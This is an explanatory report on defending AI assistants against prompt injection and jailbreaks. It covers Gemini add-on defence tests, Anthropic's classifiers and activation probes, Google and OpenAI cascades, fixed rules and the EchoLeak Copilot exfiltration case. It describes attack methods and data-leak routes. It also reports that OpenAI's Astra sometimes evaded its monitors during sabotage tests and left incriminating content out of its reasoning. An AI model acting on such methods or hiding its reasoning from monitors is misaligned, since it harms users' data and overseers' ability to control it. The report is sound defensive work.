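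Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as voices. Hobbyists imitated these signals to make free long-distance calls until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. The researchers see no straightforward way to do the same with current language models.

### Eight add-on defences against stronger attacks

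Shi and colleagues later tested spotlighting and seven other add-on defences on Gemini 2.0. The attacker tried to steal a passport number through a calendar invitation. The researchers again used TAP, the actor-critic attack and beam search, each of which had succeeded more than 96% of the time in this scenario without a defence.

The researchers ran the test in two ways. In the fixed version, they developed the injections against Gemini without the defence, then switched the defence on. In the adaptive version, the defence was on while the attack method searched for an injection. The table shows the success rate of the most effective injection from any of the three methods, with one try per conversation.

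| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes injections, with examples, before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Inserts markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
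| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Asks another model to compare the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response fits the user's request, without showing it the untrusted text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

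Of the four measures that change the prompt, only the warning helped much, and its position seems to matter a lot. In an earlier experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection in the opening instructions left the success rate of an actor-critic attack practically unchanged at 98.2%. When the researchers moved the description to after the email, the rate fell to 63.4%, and a single example in that position brought it to 19.8%. But examples placed there also lowered the quality of summaries of harmless emails, from 0.29 to as little as 0.12 on Google's internal scale.

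The warning also has a drawback. It instructed Gemini not to reveal the user's private information, but users sometimes want an assistant to do that, for instance to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers probably work better in this simple test, which involves a single theft in a single step, than they would against more complicated attacks. Even so, adding the warning to Gemini 2.5, which had already had adversarial training, cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The reminders that Google puts around emails in Gemini are similar.

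The perplexity filter did worst against fixed attacks because it looks for strings of odd tokens, which only beam search produces among the three attack methods. With the filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best injection still got through 99.8% of the time. Even at that rate, an assistant that reads fifty emails a day would wrongly reject one about every two days. Code, web addresses and mathematics also look improbable, so some users would get far more false alarms than others.

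The adaptive attack did as well as or better than the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can be misleading. The fixed actor-critic attack succeeded 18% of the time against spotlighting, but the rate rose to 82.4% when the attack was adapted to that defence.

In the other eight cases the adaptive attack did worse, but that doesn't mean the defence was strong. The adaptive attack succeeded only 14.8% of the time against the retrieved-data classifier, but injections developed without the classifier in place succeeded up to 68.2% of the time, and a real attacker can use those too. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacker's search program poor feedback without making the model harder to fool. A defender should run both tests and judge the defence by the worse result.

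Results also varied by model. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rates of fixed attacks through email from above 80% to 3% or less. This was partly because the model often failed to answer, and about two thirds of its responses under the actor-critic attack were empty. The same attack still worked 33.4% of the time on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Shi and colleagues found that their version of spotlighting, which inserts a marker every eight characters, worked mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens. Microsoft had hoped that the marks would help the model recognize whose text it was reading. If so, spotlighting may give less protection to models that are better at reading garbled text, which could explain some of the differences between models. For the same reason, the researchers expect spotlighting to be weak in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning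 of a word and so survives the marking, but they did not test this.

### Why earlier image defences failed

Image recognition research had already gone through the same cycle of good first results followed by stronger attacks. An adversarial image usually depends on many small, precisely chosen changes to its pixels, so blurring or rounding the pixels might destroy the attack while leaving the subject recognisable. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five such operations, including cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and reducing each colour value to three bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of the usual 256.

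*Feature Squeezing* (2017) used similar operations to detect attacks. The system classifies the original picture and a simplified copy, and rejects the picture if the two answers differ too much. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that the method detected some of the strongest attacks of the time with 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on small photographs.

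In these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the inventors of feature squeezing acknowledged that squeezing alone was not reliable. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then showed that existing attacks could get past the detector when run at higher strength, with little visible change to the picture.

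*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why many defences of this period looked stronger than they were. Many of them made the attacker's gradient useless without correcting the errors in the model's decision boundary. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A step such as rounding has no usable gradient. A random step, such as a random crop, gives a different gradient each time. Very long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode. In each case the usual attack fails and the defender concludes that the model is robust.

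Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each of these obstacles. An attacker can replace a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, or average over many runs of a random step. They then examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven. After that, surviving standard attacks was no longer convincing evidence that a defence was robust, and researchers had to show that they had tried to break it with attacks designed for it.

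Compression still has some value on a real platform. Most attackers there don't compute gradients, and those who do rarely have the firm's model, so they develop an attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the firm's. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine such attacks on 181 image models. The attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 25 to 49 percentage points more, on average, than the best defended substitute. The difference was smaller against defended targets, where even the least effective defended substitute reduced accuracy by 1.7 to 4.6 points more than undefended ones. Knowing whether the target has a defence can therefore help an attacker, so a firm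 may benefit from keeping this secret, although it shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

### When the model receives something the user doesn't see

Pre-processing can also create a weakness. Image models usually accept pictures only up to a certain size, so software shrinks larger ones first. Suppose it shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels on each side to 500. Each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, but some common methods calculate it from only four of them. An attacker who controls those pixels can largely determine what the small picture shows, while the large one still looks harmless to a person. If the small picture contains written instructions, an assistant may follow them even though the user never saw them.

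Engineers can remove most of the difference between the picture a user sees and the one the model receives by shrinking pictures with a method that averages over all the original pixels, or by refusing oversized pictures so that none need shrinking. Showing users the exact picture the model receives also helps, because they can then object to anything that shrinking changed.

Text has the same problem. Hines and colleagues warn against using a simple letter-swapping cipher for the encoding version of spotlighting, because an attacker who knows the cipher can send what looks like gibberish and the defence will turn it into a readable instruction. They recommend base64 because they think an attacker can't control its output. Any cleaning step that deletes or replaces characters carries a milder form of this risk, since harmless-looking fragments may join into something harmful. Later checks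 should therefore examine the cleaned text that the model will receive.

### Choosing what to use

Normalisation and the removal of invisible characters need no model and take almost no time, so nearly every platform that accepts text should start there. Perceptual hashing also takes little computation once a list of known images exists. A warning after the untrusted text adds only a few words to the prompt. Spotlighting roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted part, adding 100 to 200 tokens to a typical request by Shi and colleagues' estimate. Paraphrasing makes the user wait longer, because another model has to finish rewriting the untrusted text before the assistant can begin.

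Legitimate users are most at risk when engineers design a rule around English. Before switching on a look-alike table, engineers should run it on ordinary Russian, Persian, Hindi and Japanese messages and count the false positives for each language separately, since a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. An encoder that handles every script directly avoids much of this problem. RETVec's lead over other encoders was wider in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Engineers also need to check whether a marking scheme protects all users equally, because it may give speakers of Chinese or Japanese less protection.

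A normalisation table works the same way with any model and mainly needs updating when Unicode adds characters. Warnings, examples and spotlighting work differently from model to model, so a firm has to retest them with every new version, using both old attacks and attacks developed against the defence. The most effective add-on in the Gemini study was a separate model that compared the assistant's response with the user's request and left the input unchanged.

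## Separate models that detect attacks

The defences described so far change either the model or the text it receives. A platform can also use a separate detection model, or classifier, to check whether an input, an output or a whole exchange is an attack. Ordinary software then blocks whatever the classifier flags. The two classifiers that Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini worked this way.

Developers train assistants to be helpful across thousands of different tasks. Many jailbreaks exploit this by making a forbidden request look like something a helpful assistant would do. A detection model performs only one task and isn't trained to please the user. It outputs only a score, so an attacker who fools it gains nothing unless the assistant also complies with the request.

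A detection model is also quicker to update than an assistant. After retraining it, a firm only has to measure how many attacks it catches and how many harmless messages it flags, whereas a retrained assistant has to be checked to make sure it still writes code, translates and answers medical questions as well as before. However, a detection model also makes errors that attackers can search for.

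### From written rules to trained filters

Anthropic has described two generations of a system meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the first. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most forbidden requests in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with most of them, so a trick that works on one question is much less useful.

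The process starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without a permitted list, the filter would block too many ordinary questions.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some of them into the form of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers also add harmless queries written by contractors. To cover a new danger, they can change the list, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for a real attack.

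The researchers used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier produces a new score after every token of Claude's answer, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Scoring each token, rather than only the finished answer, lets users read the answer as Claude writes it.

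In a red-teaming exercise, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports contained a method that got even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refuses so much will stop many attacks even if it isn't good at recognising them.

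The next version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an article about the same work, reports that 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations that could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry.

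The system blocked over 95% of a set of generated attacks, but such a set can't adapt to the defence, so Anthropic also put the system online for a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to break it. The task was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

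The software around a classifier can fail too. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak, reported in the earlier bounty programme, to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of these classifiers. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the first generation by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful on its own.

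Disguises of this kind make the assistant less competent. The researchers tested two of them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who got through would receive worse advice, but the large difference between the two suggests that somebody could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

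The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks each new portion of the answer together with the prompt. This makes a disguised answer easier to recognise, because the prompt usually contains the instructions for the disguise.

They compared the two designs through another bounty programme, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in about 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to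 find.

These times are only a rough guide because there were so few finds. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, although the researchers think this made little difference. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because the language model checking the answers was larger than the old output classifier.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking all of them with the best available classifier wastes computing power. In a cascade, a detection model that needs little computing power checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a model that needs more.

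The cheap first model can have many false positives because its alarms only trigger a check by the better model. However, an attack that it misses never reaches the better model. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. If the first stage flags only 70%, the cascade catches 63% with the same second stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their collection.

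The researchers' first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.43 units, with 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share the researchers report. Making the second stage more efficient would save little, so they needed a more efficient first stage to save much more.

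This simple calculation implies that checking everything with the larger model takes about 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but a threefold saving came from a more efficient second-stage model alone. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.8, somewhat less than the estimated 2.3.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight questions. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they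 choose to spend, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

### Probes that reuse the assistant's own computation

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose its next token. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, so it doesn't have to process the text again.

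In its simplest form, the probe calculates the probability that an exchange is harmful from the activations at the current token:

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, and the probe learns both W, a list of weights, and b, a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b. The total, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability: a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%.

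Running a probe takes almost no computing power. In the researchers' example, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and a probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests because it has to score every token as it arrives, while the training data only records whether each exchange as a whole was harmful. One odd token can also produce a very high score, which would be enough to cut off a harmless answer because a single alarm stops the response.

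Cunningham and colleagues reduce such spikes by averaging each logit with the 15 before it during training. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and the sixteenth has a logit of 8. On its own, the last token would give a probability of more than 99.9%. The average is (8 − 60) / 16, or −3.25, which gives less than 4%. Harmful passages should produce high scores over many tokens in a row, so their average stays high. Averages over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

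The researchers also changed the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, the loss for an exchange is

L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for giving the wrong probability. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe gives its highest scores. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores.

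Suppose a harmful exchange begins with a harmless question about school chemistry, where the averaged logit is −4, and later reaches a forbidden subject, where it is 3. The weights are in the ratio e⁻⁴ to e³, or about 0.018 to 20, so the opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight. With equal weights, training would also push the probe to score the opening as harmful. Since the same opening occurs in harmless exchanges, the probe would give it a probability of harm of around 50%. The new weights let the probe score the opening as harmless and raise the score later, when the exchange reaches the forbidden subject.

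In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most suspicious, so training heavily penalises confident false alarms.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than for the cascade's old first stage and almost as low as for the second. However, the probe flagged harmless science questions more often.

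Averaging the probe's logit with that of the larger classifier worked better than either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mixture did almost as well. Because the attacks were recorded, they could not adapt to the probe, and only new red-teaming could show how well it would detect attacks that did.

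### What the complete system achieved

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two logits, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. The first row is Anthropic's newer implementation of the first generation.

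| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

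Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. With an increase that small, a firm has little financial reason to leave any conversation unchecked.

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that reduction came before it added exchange classifiers, cascades or probes. The newer implementation of the first generation had already lowered the refusal rate to 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic measured its 0.05% rate by having the system score real traffic in the background from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

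The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because the rate of 0.0051 is based on one vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt had the same small probability of success, testers would find one or none by chance about one time in eight. The plain cascade's rate would have produced fewer than two, so the data show no clear improvement over it.

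The conditions also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the red-teamers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged participants from reporting methods that would have counted as high-risk. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

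The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming found a universal jailbreak. These results suggest that the final system is hard to break, but given what outside experts did to the plain cascade, they don't show that a patient attacker with automated tools would fail.

### Why a small false positive rate matters

An accurate detection model can still be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags, because attacks are rare. Suppose a platform handles a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. A model that catches 90% of attacks flags 900 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless exchanges, it produces 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flagged exchange in twelve is a real attack.

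With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the same model produces about 500 false alarms, and almost two thirds of the flagged exchanges are attacks. A platform can do much more with these alarms, even though the model catches no more attacks than before. If the platform suspended every account that triggered an alarm, it would still punish hundreds of innocent people, but they would no longer be the majority of those suspended.

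Attacks involving the most dangerous subjects probably make up much less than 0.1% of queries. Anthropic's article describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries that the system refused, so real and false alarms together come to only 500 per million. If attacks made up 0.1% of this traffic and the system caught 90% of them, real alarms alone would come to 900 per million.

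Suppose instead that there are 100 attacks in a million exchanges. A model that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest still produces about 500 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are real. A single alarm may then justify nothing stronger than a refusal.

The calculation also shows why cascades work well. Anthropic's probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges per million. Even if 1,000 of these were attacks, more than 98% of the probe's alarms would be false. That rate would be unacceptable if every alarm led to a refusal, but users don't notice when a second check clears their exchange.

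An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between users. Even if the rate is 0.05% across all users, a chemistry teacher may be refused every week. A firm should measure the rate separately for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, as well as for the whole platform.

### Probes and cascades in Gemini

Google DeepMind has developed a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes in the study read only what the user sends, whereas Anthropic's system also monitors the model's answer.

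The researchers' main difficulty was long inputs. The simplest probes average their scores over the whole text, so 50 harmful tokens out of 50,000 contribute only a thousandth of the average. Another common design learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it raised too many false alarms on long texts. Training directly on long texts would help, but it costs more than ten times as much for similar results.

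Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One new design, MultiMax, uses several small scoring functions. The probe takes each function's highest score on any token and adds these together, so the score for a harmful passage stays the same no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. Another design averages the scores over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which reduces the effect of a single odd token, much as Anthropic's averaging does. The new designs worked better on long inputs, but the researchers also needed varied training data, and jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult.

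Their cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the higher one as attacks, and sends the rest to a larger language model. This model is Gemini itself with instructions on what to look for, so it needs no special training. When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. The researchers also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost.

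Kramár and colleagues at Google found that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence Claude's answer more easily than its activations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions, which is much harder than getting a single request past a filter. But Google's finding is a good reason not to treat probes as secure just because they read a model's activations.

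### OpenAI's detection models and monitors

OpenAI has also used cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the cascade OpenAI described for GPT-5 in 2025 began with a fast classifier that only determined whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a second model that required more compute judged the conversation. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of an attack. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter sends all biology conversations to the second stage, including harmless ones about homework, so it saves less compute on a platform with many scientists.

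OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how its latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is defended against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, adds classifiers that act during a conversation, and later searches stored records for abuse. For the previous model, GPT-5.6, it added "activation classifiers", which, like probes, read a model's activations. For Astra, it improved the system's ability to connect a user's activity across conversations. This could catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking chats, but it also requires the platform to analyse more of its users' history.

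On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase mainly to new training methods, so the figure is little evidence of how well its detection models work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, also reports jailbreak tests on Astra without the production classifiers. These tests help in judging the assistant alone, but they don't measure how much the classifiers add.

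Microsoft and Meta also build detection models. Microsoft offers its cloud customers Prompt Shields, which checks both users' prompts and documents from other people. Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download and run, classifies prompts and answers by type of harm.

A detection model that looks for dangerous subjects gives little protection against indirect prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be as ordinary as "forward this email". The detection model has to look for instructions in text that should contain only information, as Google's does when it scans emails for Gemini, or check whether the assistant is doing something the user didn't ask for.

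OpenAI now does the second kind of check on a large scale. Classifiers examine Astra's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, but for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI built these monitors mainly to catch the model overstepping its authority when no attacker is involved, but an injected instruction can lead to the same kind of action.

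The monitors cover every use of Astra outside OpenAI that involves tools, at what the system card calls a "significant compute cost". OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss an attack if the model leaves out the evidence. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw this behavior mostly in tests where it told the model to hide, and Astra broke security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But an attacker who controls what Astra reads could try to give it the same instruction, so OpenAI can't rely on the written reasoning alone to detect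 attacks.

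## Limiting what a deceived model can do, and combining the layers

Suppose every defence described so far has failed. A malicious email has got past the spam filter and the detection models, and the assistant now treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task. The damage still depends on ordinary software, because a language model only produces text. To send an email, the model writes a request that includes the recipient and the message, and a separate program can either carry out the request or block it.

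Microsoft (2025) designs its assistants so that an injection can succeed without harming the customer. It compares this to older software protections that stop a programming error from becoming a security breach. Microsoft likewise tells developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable.

The company distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Training, warnings and detection models are probabilistic. A fixed rule in the surrounding software can be deterministic, but its guarantee covers only the attacks that the rule describes.

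### Fixed rules and confirmations

An attacker who controls an assistant usually wants to steal the user's data or act in the user's name. One of the simplest ways to steal data is through an image. If an assistant's answer includes an image stored on another server, the user's browser fetches it without the user clicking anything. An injection can make the assistant put private information into the image's address, so the browser sends that information to the server's owner.

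Software can close this route by never loading external images, as Google does in Gemini. Microsoft also blocked it after security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a leak. The company then looked for variants and stopped its assistants from producing certain untrusted links. These rules work even if the injection goes undetected.

A rule about links doesn't stop data from leaking by other routes. An assistant that can write to a public website can publish the data there. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool. This is slow because each use or non-use conveys one bit, and a nine-digit passport number would take about 30 bits.

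A firm can also limit what the assistant can read, since an injection can't make it leak a file it can't open. Assistants often have the same access as their users, which is convenient but also gives that access to an attacker who manipulates the assistant. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and prevent Copilot, its assistant for office work, from summarising them.

Stricter rules depend on what the assistant has already read. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by its origin and sensitivity, and keeps those labels as the data moves between tools. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the software can block any request to send private data outside the company. Microsoft has built a research system called FIDES on this principle. Shi and colleagues recommend combining Gemini's training with a related design, CaMeL, which treats the model as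 an untrusted component.

Another option is to set the plan before the assistant reads any untrusted text. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, the plan is to fetch the emails and write the summary. The software rejects any other step, so instructions in an email can't make the assistant forward the inbox. This works less well when the user says, "Do what Anna asks in her email", because nobody knows the necessary steps until the assistant has read it. An injection can also falsify the summary without adding a step.

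When no rule fits, the software can leave the decision to the user. Copilot drafts emails in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send them. If a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the events it found and waits for confirmation.

The user has to see exactly what will happen, including a message's recipient and full text. Ordinary software should produce the description of the action, because a deceived model might describe it misleadingly. Microsoft acknowledges that confirmations make a product less pleasant to use. Frequent confirmations are probably also less effective, since people get used to approving them without reading.

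### One request through Gemini's layers

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* follows one request through the layers of defense around Gemini when it browses websites, runs code and works with a user's files. A user with a surprisingly high electricity bill of $389 asks Gemini to find out what happened by checking the utility company's website and the old statements in their email. Google explains each layer's purpose but gives no error rates, so the weaknesses described here are inferences from the design.

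Gemini works on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, which the hardware isolates from other machines. A harmful script there can't directly damage the user's laptop. However, Gemini needs the bills and emails for its task, and isolation alone doesn't stop it from leaking them through a connection the task also requires.

When Gemini reaches the utility's sign-in page, it hands control of the browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. Google's password manager can fill in a saved password without showing it to the model, so an injection can't get Gemini to reveal it. But Gemini then controls a browser signed in to the account, and an attacker could use an injection to try to misuse that access.

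Gemini now reads the old statements and some web pages about electricity prices. A fake promotional email could contain instructions to collect details from the inbox and send them to an outside address. Classifiers scan the email before it reaches the planner, which decides the next step. Other checks look for signs of injection as Gemini reads. Both could miss an attack with unfamiliar wording.

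If an attack deceives Gemini, fixed rules still restrict which addresses the model can open or send information to. These rules work alongside Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. The rules may not stop a leak through a permitted site, such as one where anyone can post and read comments.

Gemini then writes scripts to compare the household's hourly electricity use with the prices. It finds that the heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. A layer called Policy Guardian checks every command, file change and script before it runs. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations, and a language model judges doubtful ones against the user's request and the history of the session. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user about it, or tell the planner to find a safer method.

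This layer also helps when there is no attacker, because a planner may try a reckless shortcut after an earlier step fails. Its main weakness is that a language model makes the difficult decisions. An attacker might deceive that model too, or spread a harmful operation over several commands that each look routine. Policy Guardian keeps the session history partly to catch operations split up this way, but it may still miss them.

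Before Gemini sends a message or changes anything on a website, another layer, the Action Safety Agent, compares the specific action with the original request and the steps taken so far. It asks the user to confirm actions with serious consequences, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. In a task about an electricity bill, an email to a stranger should look out of place, but a switch to the wrong tariff would probably be harder to notice because it is related to the task.

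Google describes no layer that checks whether Gemini's answer is true. A dishonest web page could lead Gemini to answer that an expensive tariff would save money, and the user would then willingly confirm the switch. Neither restricting links nor asking for confirmation prevents this, because the attacker only needs the user to trust the answer.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at a start-up called Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone a single email. They had spent about three months working out how the assistant functioned. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions. Copilot followed them, searching internal files for sensitive information and concealing where the instructions had come from.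 The attack put emails, spreadsheets and chats at risk, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had several defences. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral named after the flaw, reports that the attack evaded both Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections and the software that removed links. The failure of link removal shows that rules can have gaps too, because programmers have to anticipate every form a link can take.

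Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, attributed the flaw to agents processing trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Aim sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from publicity about such flaws, but the National Cyber Security Centre's article gives essentially the same explanation for prompt injection in general.

The repair took about five months. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company finished the patch that month. Gruss told Goldman that this was unusually slow, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that it was adding more layers of defence.

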